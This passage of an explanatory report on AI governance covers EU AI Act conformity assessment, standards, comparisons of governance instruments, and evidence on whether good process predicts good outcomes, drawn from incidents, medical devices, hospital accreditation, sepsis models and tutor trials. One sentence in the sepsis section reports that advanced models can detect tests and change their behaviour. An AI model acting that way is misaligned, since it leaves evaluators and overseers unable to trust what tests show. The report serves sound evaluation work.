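| **AI in regulated products** (Annex I) | Whoever the law on that product designates | 2 August 2028 |

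A provider that assesses itself follows *Annex VI* of the Act. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, that the AI system described in its technical file meets the requirements, and that its development process and its monitoring after sale match the file. No outsider has to see the system. The employer in the example above would therefore receive CE-marked screening software that the seller itself had approved. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark, so the buyer can tell whether an outsider was involved.

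A notified body does more than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it examines and monitors the provider's quality management system, and it also examines the technical file for the particular AI system. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests of its own. This route can therefore produce evidence about the system's outputs that someone outside the company has checked. According to the law firm Steptoe, the 2026 amendments limit the need for outside assessment of regulated products. If the law on a product lets its maker rely on harmonised standards without an outside assessor, the maker does not need one merely because the product contains high-risk AI.

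Outcome evidence enters the process at step 5. Monitoring a screening tool in use could reveal that it rejects qualified applicants from one group more often than from another. At the time of sale, however, the provider has only a plan for collecting such evidence, and the self-assessment covers that plan.

#### Why the dates moved

The rules for Annex III were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, and some guidance still gives that date, as does *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, published in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026, amended the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, puts the delay at 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I, and attributes it to a shortage of harmonised standards and notified bodies.

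The Act presumes that a provider who follows a harmonised standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for producing these standards. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first, EN 18286, in July 2026. The standard became applicable on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, and the others were still in development that month.

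EN 18286 covers only the quality management system, so a provider that follows it can be presumed to conform with Article 17, but not with the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight. ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because it is not a harmonised standard under the Act. A seller who calls a hiring tool "AI Act compliant" in December 2026 is claiming to meet rules that do not yet apply to the tool and for which most of the official standards are unfinished. The buyer should ask to see the technical file.

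The standards will largely determine how demanding the Act is in practice, and the bodies writing them, CEN and CENELEC, are private associations. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the two bodies' work on AI more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Why lawmakers prescribe process

In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), a study of rules on food safety, industrial accidents and toxic chemicals, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer give the standard explanation for why a law meant to protect people from harm might focus on procedures. They distinguish three kinds of rule. For a food factory, a technology-based rule would require a certain kind of oven. A performance-based rule would set a maximum number of bacteria in the finished food and leave the method to the factory. A management-based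 rule would require the factory to work out where contamination could occur, plan how to prevent it, and keep records of carrying out the plan.

A technology-based rule works if companies are similar enough for one solution to suit them all, and a performance-based rule works if the regulator can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules make most sense when neither condition holds. Companies then know far more about their risks than the regulator does, and requiring them to plan puts that knowledge to use. But a company may know how to reduce a risk without wanting to pay for it, so regulators have to check that its plans are serious and that it follows them.

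Much of AI fits this description. No single design rule would suit both a system that grades exams and one that controls a power grid. An applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects may never find out. But some results are easy to observe. Amsterdam could have counted how often its algorithm led inspectors to an illegal rental. For a system like that, lawmakers could set a minimum success rate, and a buyer has little reason to accept procedures instead of the count.

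The AI Act mixes these approaches. It requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires providers to state that level in the instructions, but it sets no general minimum. It also allows the Commission to extend outside assessment to the other areas in Annex III, which now rely on self-assessment. The Commission must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will need outcome evidence to judge the first.

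### Legal credit for following a framework

Texas gives companies a legal reason to adopt a recognised process. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with intent to cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination or suicide. A defendant is not liable if it discovered the violation through an internal review and it "substantially complies" with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. It can also avoid liability if it discovered the violation through its own testing or feedback from others.

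This rewards companies for looking for violations and finding them, which is better than rewarding them for having a policy. A company that adopts NIST's framework and never reviews anything could not use the defence. But the defence does not depend on how many people the violation had already harmed. NIST's framework has no pass mark and NIST does not certify anyone against it, so the state's attorney general and the courts will have to decide what substantial compliance means. Until they do, companies have good reason to keep thorough records of the steps they took, and somewhat less reason to measure effects on users.

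A provider, by contrast, can benefit from the European presumption without having discovered anything. If an authority doubts the provider's compliance, the presumption requires the authority to show where the provider falls short. Neither law gives a company credit for achieving better results than a competitor.

### A comparison of ten instruments

Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten instruments for governing AI, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. They chose the ten for variety, read the public documents, and scored each instrument "strong", "partial" or "none" on several dimensions. The table gives their scores on four of those dimensions.

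| Instrument | Impact | Assurance | Lifecycle | Market signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UNESCO recommendation and assessment methods** | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| **OECD principles and due diligence guidance** | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| **NIST framework** | Partial | Partial | Strong | None |
| **EU AI Act, high-risk rules** | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| **ISO/IEC 42001** | None | Strong | Strong | None |
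| **HELM Safety**, a benchmark | None | Partial | Partial | None |
| **Canada's impact assessment** | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| **IEEE CertifAIEd**, a certification scheme | Partial | Strong | Partial | Partial |
| **Digital Trust Label**, a Swiss consumer label | Partial | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| **Corporate toolchains**, such as Microsoft's | Partial | None | Partial | None |

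The instruments did better on measurement, where seven were strong, and on credibility, where eight were. Only UNESCO's was strong on legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have a say. The main finding is that none of the ten requires evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. A company could satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and NIST's framework and still sell a product with no measurable benefit to anyone.

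The individual scores deserve less confidence than the main finding. Papakonstantinou and colleagues did the scoring themselves and do not report whether other people would reach the same scores. They leave their full reasons to a companion document. Their publisher has a stake in certification, so low scores for market signalling also suit its interests. They mention eight dimensions in the text but show only seven in the table, and do not explain the missing one.

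The "none" for ISO/IEC 42001 on impact is especially hard to understand. The standard requires a company to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to document the results. If asking about impact is enough for a "partial", as it seems to be for Canada's questionnaire, ISO/IEC 42001 should have one too. If the column measures whether an instrument requires evidence of benefit, all ten should score "none". Some definition may explain both scores, but a buyer should not conclude from the table that companies with this certificate can ignore their effects on people.

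The AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001 both require companies to look for harm and reduce it, but neither requires them to show a benefit. This main finding does not depend on the scores, because anyone can check it against the instruments' requirements. Leaving out a requirement to show benefit is defensible for many products. A carmaker, for example, does not have to prove that its customers' journeys are worthwhile, because the customers can judge that for themselves. The omission is harder to defend when an authority or employer chooses the system and other people, such as visa applicants or job seekers, bear the consequences.

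The finding also covers only the ten instruments, which do not include industry-specific laws. If AI software counts as a medical device, for example, the European Union's medical device rules require its maker to provide clinical evidence and show that the benefits to patients outweigh the risks.

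## Whether good process predicts good outcomes

A buyer can learn something about an AI system from policies, impact assessments and certificates only if organisations with better procedures usually get better results. People who design such checks tend to take this for granted. Kim and colleagues call it a "widely accepted premise" and do not test it. They note that a rigorous test would need to follow systems in several fields over a long period. Nobody seems to have done that for AI, so most of the useful evidence comes from hospitals, factories and websites. In those fields, good process often goes with somewhat better results, but some procedures made no measurable difference, and one well-known seal was associated with worse results.

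### AI incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents to see whether organisations had the procedures that regulators expect. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and kept cases from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, misinformation and other cases that had little to do with how an organisation governs its own system. They then used software to search the reports for signs that the organisation had met nine provisions: two from the EU AI Act, five from NIST's framework and two from the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. In 77.1 per cent of the incidents, the software found no sign of the post-market monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

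The results differed most according to who noticed the failure. The organisation's own monitoring caught 24 of the incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. Of the 24, 87.5 per cent at least partly met the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 per cent of the 456. The gap was much smaller on NIST's framework, at 95.8 per cent compared with 58.1 per cent.

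Mumtaz and colleagues think monitoring plausibly improves compliance, but they warn that selection bias rules out a causal conclusion. The database includes only failures that became public. It omits faults that companies found and repaired before anyone outside noticed, as well as companies that had no failures. The 24 incidents are therefore unusual, because a company found the problem itself and the public still heard about it. Some of these companies probably disclosed the problem voluntarily, which well-run companies are more likely to do. Good management in general could then explain both the monitoring and the compliance.

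The software assessed compliance with the monitoring rule partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that internal monitoring caught counted as evidence of monitoring. Part of the 17-fold gap therefore follows from how compliance was measured.

Even without these flaws, the study would only compare one kind of process evidence with another. All 480 cases are failures, so they cannot show whether companies that monitor their systems have fewer or milder failures. The low rates also don't mean that most of these organisations broke the law, because the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. The rates mostly show how little outsiders learn about what an organisation was monitoring when its system failed.

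A better study would record how a large group of companies govern their AI, then count each company's incidents over the following years relative to how much it uses AI. No published study appears to do this. Some of the data exist. The AI Company Data Initiative's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on information about almost 3,000 companies. The incident data are weaker. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report incidents so differently that they are hard to compare. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, gathered 9,705 entries from three databases and classified the reported responses, but did not verify that anyone carried out a response or that it reduced harm. Chen (2026), in *AI Safety Governance and Corporate Innovation Speed*, has governance data on Chinese listed companies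 from 2019 to 2024, but compares them with the speed of innovation, not with incidents.

Three consulting firms, all of which sell advice on responsible AI, have published figures that link good process to fewer failures or risks. BCG's *Responsible AI Is About More than Avoiding Risk* reports nearly 30 per cent fewer failures at companies that expand their responsible AI programme before they expand their use of AI. EY reports that companies with real-time monitoring and oversight committees see "far fewer risks". PwC puts the reduction in incidents at up to half, but it simulated hypothetical companies, so the result depends on the assumptions in its model. The BCG and EY figures come from surveys, which may understate the benefit of good process if companies with poor monitoring miss their failures, or overstate it if managers who are proud of their programme play failures down. Nobody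 knows which error is larger.

### AI medical devices

Medical devices offer a better test, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each device and records of recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched the two for 950 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them, some repeatedly. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and the period of clearance (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Recalls were more strongly associated with the manufacturer being a listed company, with odds 5.9 times as high. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early. Another possibility is that listed companies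 sell more units, so more users can notice a fault.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices and found a weaker link. Manufacturers recalled 2.6 per cent of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 per cent of those without one. But products that included hardware had over four times the recall risk of software-only products, and the study's model accounted for this. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the model estimated a one-year recall risk of 3.7 per cent with a clinical study and 4.9 per cent without. Both estimates are very uncertain because only 43 devices were recalled. A clinical study is probably a mildly good sign, but these data can't establish much more.

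Recalls are also an imperfect measure of outcomes, because a device can harm patients for years without being recalled. Direct evidence is scarce. As the title of *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates, hardly any of these products have been studied to see whether patients do better.

### Structure, process and outcome in medicine

Medicine has a much longer record of comparing procedures with results. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) divided the evidence on quality into three types. Structure is the setting, such as the buildings, the equipment, and the qualifications and organisation of staff. Process is what doctors and nurses do for the patient, such as ordering the right tests and justifying the treatment. Outcome is what happens to the patient, such as recovery, disability or death.

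Good structure should lead to good process, and good process to good outcomes, but each link needs its own proof. Donabedian warned that the effects of structure on process and outcomes were often not well established. In this scheme, an AI company's ethics board and written policy are structure, while testing a particular system and correcting its faults are process. "Process evidence" about AI usually covers both, although an ethics board is one step further from outcomes than testing is.

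*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports an experiment in which 63 students and 105 professional software developers responded to 11 short ethical cases. Telling participants to consider the code of ethics of the ACM, the main association of computer scientists, had no observed effect on their decisions. The cases were hypothetical, and a company can enforce its own code in ways that a researcher can't. Still, the result gives buyers reason not to assume that a published code changes what developers do.

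Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of medical care, but he did not think assessors could rely on them alone. Patients may die for reasons unrelated to their care, and some results take decades to appear. Even when deaths clearly rise, a hospital can't tell from that alone which step went wrong. Assessors can use process evidence to find the fault, but only if the records are accurate. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported a particular abnormality in 60 to 65 per cent of samples from one kind of operation. An investigator had the evidence checked and found that the true figure was between 5 and 8 per cent.

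The dispute continued in the 1970s. *Measuring the Quality of Medical Care* (1979) describes an expert committee that wanted to tie all quality assurance to measured results. One member, Mildred Morehead, dissented because she thought restricting the evaluation of process would damage efforts to improve medical practice.

### Hospital accreditation and deaths

Hospital accreditation works much like the certification of an AI management system, with the advantage for researchers that hospitals also count their deaths.

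The largest American comparison covered 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over at 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2 per cent died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6 per cent at unaccredited ones. The difference was not statistically significant by the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Among surgical patients, the rate was 2.4 per cent in both groups. However, state agencies inspected the unaccredited hospitals, so the study compared two kinds of inspection. It suggests that private accreditation has little advantage over state inspection, but it doesn't show what would happen without any inspection.

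Pellegrini (2019) argued that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve, and counted 170 published articles with a statistical analysis, of which 79 per cent favoured accreditation or certification and 2 per cent went against it. A count like this gives a trivial benefit the same weight as a large one, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five did not, and none concluded that accreditation was harmful overall. Some of the studies found fewer deaths at hospitals that followed the standards more closely.

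Findings depend heavily on how a study accounts for changes that were already under way. The South Korean study *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* compared the same hospitals before and after accreditation and found that fewer patients died within 30 days of a heart attack or stroke. But treatment for both conditions was already improving. A Taiwanese study, *Cardiogenic shock in Taiwan from 2003 to 2017 (CSiT-15 study)*, allowed for the existing trend when it examined an accreditation scheme for heart attack care. It found no overall effect on hospital deaths among patients whose hearts could no longer pump enough blood.

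Husabø, Nilsen and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of external inspections on sepsis detection and treatment*, studied 7,407 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at Norwegian hospitals that inspectors visited in a partly random order. After the inspections, the odds that a patient received antibiotics within an hour were 2.16 times as high as before. If half the patients had received them in time before the inspections, about 68 per cent would have afterwards. Deaths also fell, but the fall was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for changes over time. The inspections very probably changed what staff did, but it is uncertain whether they saved lives, and an effect on deaths would be harder to detect in a sample of this size.

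#### Inspection without warning

The most persuasive evidence that behaviour affects outcomes comes from unannounced hospital inspections. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) studied Medicare admissions at 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012. It compared patients admitted during a week when inspectors were present with those admitted in the three weeks before and after. Hospitals didn't know when the inspectors would come, so the two groups should have been similar, and they were on the characteristics the researchers checked.

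Among patients admitted in inspection weeks, 7.03 per cent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 per cent in other weeks. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or a little over one death per thousand admissions. At major teaching hospitals, the difference was 0.38 points. According to a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, mortality returned to its earlier level when the inspection weeks ended. Barnett and colleagues could not identify what staff had done differently, since infections and other measures of safety did not change significantly.

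A hospital had the same accreditation in all seven weeks, and presumably the same written procedures, but people worked more carefully in some weeks than in others. A buyer can't tell from a certificate how carefully people usually work.

A Danish trial complicates the case for making all inspections unannounced. In *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 12 hospitals to surprise visits and 11 to visits on a known date. Inspectors rated departments on 113 indicators, and in both groups about 96 per cent of their ratings on the main scale were the highest possible. Surprise visits found only 0.6 percentage points more non-compliance, a difference that could easily be chance.

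The most likely explanation is that the Danish hospitals that knew the date had little reason to prepare, because the researchers had agreed not to publish the individual results or let them affect accreditation. A surprise visit should reveal more when a bad result has consequences for the organisation. Australia now requires short-notice inspections for all its hospitals, but *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* is still only a plan for studying how they affect safety culture.

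### ISO standards, pollution plans and privacy seals

ISO/IEC 42001 is used to certify an organisation's procedures, as are two older standards, ISO 9001 for quality management and ISO 14001 for environmental management. The results for the older two are mostly favourable, but companies choose whether to apply, and well-managed ones may be more likely to do so.

*Strengthening organizational performance through accreditation research* describes a European project that compared hospitals on 229 quality and safety criteria. The 34 accredited hospitals scored 66.9 per cent, the 10 with only an ISO 9000-family certificate scored 60.0 per cent, and the 27 with neither scored 51.2 per cent. These scores don't measure patients' survival. The article also describes earlier research that linked accreditation to better leadership and organisational culture but found weaker evidence of a link to clinical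 performance.

David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared California firms that adopted ISO 9001 with similar firms that did not, nearly a thousand in all. The adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales grew about 9 per cent more. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. These are benefits to owners and employees, and the study did not measure whether customers got better products.

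Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005) is closer to the question for AI, because pollution harms people outside the company. They analysed over 3,000 American facilities covered by the Clean Air Act and found that those with an ISO 14001 certificate reduced their emissions more than those without. The result held when they controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and compliance record, and tried to correct for facilities choosing whether to seek certification.

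Mandatory rules largely avoid the bias that comes from studying volunteers. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007), Lori Bennear studied 14 American states that required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce it, but generally did not oblige them to carry out the plan. She compared plants in these states with plants elsewhere, using several years of data on about 31,000 plants. The planning requirement reduced reported toxic releases by roughly 30 per cent, but the effect was detectable for only about six years. Perhaps factories found the cheap improvements first, or the planning became routine. The plants reported their own releases, and states that pass such laws may differ in other ways, but this is still good evidence that compulsory planning can change results for the public.

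Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011), however, found that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more likely to be untrustworthy than those without one. Based on safety ratings from automated tests for problems such as spyware and unwanted email, 5.4 per cent of the sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other sites. TRUSTe mostly checked what a site declared about its own practices, so a site could qualify without treating users well, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was stricter about whom it admitted, did not show this pattern.

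TRUSTe later became TrustArc, which now sells a Responsible AI Certification. Edelman's result is about the old privacy seal and can't be applied to the new certification. But it does mean that a buyer should find out what an applicant has to prove to get a seal before counting the seal in the applicant's favour.

### When procedures are worth relying on

Process evidence is most useful when research has already shown that the step works. If a treatment is known to save lives, a hospital can measure how many patients receive it instead of waiting to count deaths. Few responsible AI practices have that kind of support. Testing a hiring tool for different error rates between groups should help, because it can reveal faults that the developer can fix before release, but nobody knows how much discrimination such tests prevent. There is even less evidence that appointing an AI ethics officer helps.

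Whether a vendor follows a step matters as much as which step it chooses. A buyer can learn more about this by asking for the monitoring records from three ordinary dates in the past year, without disclosing the dates in advance, than by reading a report prepared for an audit. If the vendor can produce the records within an hour or two, its staff probably do the monitoring routinely, but if it needs three weeks, it may be assembling them for the first time.

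A buyer learns least from a badge that is easy to get and based entirely on evidence from the applicant. Both careful and careless companies can get such a badge, and the careless ones may want it more. The Danish and American inspections suggest that more serious consequences give companies a reason to comply, but also a reason to comply only while inspectors are present. A scheme with serious consequences therefore needs surprise visits more than one that only offers advice.

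### The value of a fair process in itself

Good results can be luck, especially when accidents are rare. Suppose a careless company has a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident each year and a careful one has a 0.2 per cent chance. The careless company still has a 90 per cent chance of going five years without one, compared with 99 per cent for the careful company. Five years without an accident would barely distinguish them, even though one is ten times as dangerous. A regulator would be more likely to tell them apart by looking at how each company tests and monitors its systems.

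That is a reason to use process as evidence of future results. A separate argument is that people are owed a fair process whatever the results. Suppose two families equally need the only available council flat. An official could draw lots or give the flat to a friend's family. The outcome is equally good either way, because one family in need gets a home and the other doesn't. But the family that loses to the friend has a legitimate complaint, and a measure of how well the council houses people would not reflect that complaint.

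The same applies to reasons and appeals. A system that decides 99 per cent of benefit claims correctly gets 1,000 out of 100,000 wrong, and a claimant can't learn from the average whether hers is one of them. If the agency tells her it refused her claim because of her income, she can check the figure and challenge it. A reason is also useful to someone whose claim was correctly refused, since she may be able to change her circumstances or apply for something else.

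Internal procedures don't necessarily inform the people affected by a decision or give them a way to challenge it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which examines how the US state of North Carolina governs AI, points out that an agency may have a duty that no affected person can invoke. The agency can fulfil all its internal duties while the person concerned never learns that it used AI. Even a thorough assessment form in the agency's files can't replace a letter that explains the decision and says where to appeal.

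Appeals are valuable largely because they correct mistakes, and a more accurate system would need fewer of them. But a concern for outcomes alone doesn't account for the family that lost the flat, and even a very accurate system leaves some people with a wrong decision and no other remedy. Fair procedures also cost money and take time, and a long wait for a hearing can itself do harm. A polite explanation doesn't make up for a system that wrongly refuses a third of applicants. An agency that offers appeals should at least track what share of them succeed, because a high share is an early warning that the system is making mistakes.

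## Measuring what a deployed system does to people

An outcome claim compares what happened to people while a system was in use with what would have happened to them without it. "Our sepsis software saves lives" is too vague to test because it doesn't specify whose lives, over what period or compared with what care. Test scores don't provide this information either, as the best-known American sepsis prediction software shows.

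### Why test scores are not enough

More than half of US hospitals use software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates every 15 minutes how likely each patient is to develop sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so guessing would achieve 0.5.

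Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital and measured an AUC of 0.63. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays and that the model missed 1,709 of them. The model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

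The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic's figures differed from the Michigan team's because they defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases by billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that definition by detecting signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis, which doesn't help the doctor. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened.

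Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which broadly matched Epic's reported 0.83 to 0.86 and shows that a developer's own figures can be reliable. But more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025. The second version also still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 74 to 87 per cent of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so hospitals can't safely copy each other's settings.

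The same model can also get very different scores depending on what the evaluator counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUC of 0.86 for the model's second version when each hospital stay counts once, and 0.62 when every prediction during the stay counts. When every prediction counted, the model gave about 24 false alerts for each true one.

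All of these figures are output evidence. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, so it can't show whether the alerts save lives. Staff may ignore the alerts, as the operators did in the cardiac arrest pilot, or patients might have received antibiotics just as early without them. Test scores for the most advanced models have a further weakness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that these models can increasingly detect a test and adjust their behaviour.

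### From a claim to a study

Anyone who wants to show an effect on people has five things to do:

1. Name the outcome and the people. For a sepsis alert, this could be death within 30 days among adults who arrive through the emergency department. For a hiring tool, the selection rates that New York City requires employers to have audited are only part of the answer, since they leave open whether the tool turned away people who could have done the job.
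2. Choose the comparison, which should be what people would realistically get without the system. A benefits chatbot that answers 80 per cent of questions correctly is an improvement on a telephone line that nobody answers, but not on a caseworker who gets 95 per cent right.
3. Choose the design, meaning how to find the people to compare.
4. Fix the sample size and the method of analysis before looking at any results. A team that checks its data every week and stops at the first good result will often find an effect that isn't real.
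5. Keep measuring, because the system, its users and the people it affects will all change.

Three designs are common for the third step:

| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomised trial** | Chance decides which people, classrooms or hospitals get the system | It is slow and expensive, and the participants may differ from later users |
| **Before and after** | Researchers compare the same place before and after it adopts the system | Anything else that changed in the meantime could explain the difference |
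| **Matched comparison** | Researchers compare users of the system with similar people who don't use it | The two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded |

Randomisation tends to balance even the differences that nobody thought of. It's feasible more often than it might seem. A company that can't install a product everywhere at once has to start with some sites anyway, and it can choose the order at random.

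### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

Few AI products have been through a trial as good as the one Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal practice. In the other group, AI software assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and helped them detect suspicious areas. The table adds detection rates from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

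| | With AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women** | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| **Share of all cancers that screening found** (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women** | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| **Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared** (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The higher sensitivity was statistically significant, but the trial's main outcome was cancers that appear between screenings, shown in the third row. The last screening missed these cancers or they grew quickly, so they are a better indicator of women's health than the number of cancers found at screening.

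These cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI support, at about 82 women against 93. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 35 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent. The researchers set out to show that AI support was not more than 20 per cent worse than two radiologists, and they narrowly did. They did not show that it was better on this outcome, so a seller who advertises "12 per cent fewer missed cancers" is claiming too much.

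A standard formula gives the number of people *n* needed in each group to detect a change in risk from p₁ to p₂. It assumes the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change if it is real:

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, *n* is about 590,000, or eleven times the number of women in each group. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting an effect half as large requires about four times as many people. This is why studies of rare outcomes often measure a more frequent outcome as a substitute.

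The number of cancers detected is one such substitute. Its weakness is overdiagnosis, which means finding tumours that would never have caused trouble. Each of these tumours raises the sensitivity and exposes a woman to treatment she didn't need. The European panel thinks the extra detections are a real benefit, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but harmless tumours also tend to be small, and only longer follow-up can show how many women benefited.

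The result also comes from one country and one AI product. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pooled accuracy studies and found an average AUC of about 0.89 for software working alone, but the figure in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. A clinic elsewhere would still need to check the software on its own patients.

### AI tutors: different results in different settings

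Trials of AI tutors show that results depend on the setting. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Randomly chosen classrooms used Google's Gemini tutor in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Teachers planned those lessons, students worked in pairs, and each lesson ended with a class discussion. Scores in those classrooms rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, enough to move a median student to the 60th percentile.

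*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 30 instructors at an American university. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, enough to move a student from the middle to about the 36th percentile.

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) had instructors design AI tools for their own courses, then randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later. Exam scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) had earlier found a gain of 0.23 standard deviations among students preparing for a single exam.

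| Trial | Setting | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Fab AI | Teacher-led mathematics lessons, Sierra Leone | +0.26 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by instructors, 19 universities | +0.32 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 university students preparing for one exam | +0.23 |
| Liu and colleagues | Tutor built into courses at one US university | −0.37 |

Li and colleagues attribute their good result to the instructors, who know their own students, and contrast it with centrally designed tools. This explanation is plausible, but their trial did not test it, because no class used a centrally designed tool. The trials also differ in the students' ages, the subjects and the measure of learning. Li and colleagues used supervised exams in which students could not use AI, while Liu and colleagues used final grades.

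Design details can matter in ways that even specialists don't expect. Fischer and colleagues found that students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor did significantly better than students who had to try the reading by themselves first, a rule many teachers would want. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, concluded from an experiment with mathematics practice that the tutor's value depended on a structure that helped students learn from their mistakes.

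An average can also hide who benefits. In Sierra Leone, stronger students gained more. According to the trial's estimates, a student who started one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06 standard deviations. Google and Fab AI acknowledge this, and write that the lesson structure and the teachers were as essential as the technology. An American university that buys Gemini because of this trial would get the same model without the lesson structure and teachers that were part of the trial.

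Three further details of these trials are worth checking in any outcome study:

- *Who measured the outcome.* Google had an interest in the result, so it hired an outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, to write and administer the tests. The company scored them without knowing which students had used Gemini.
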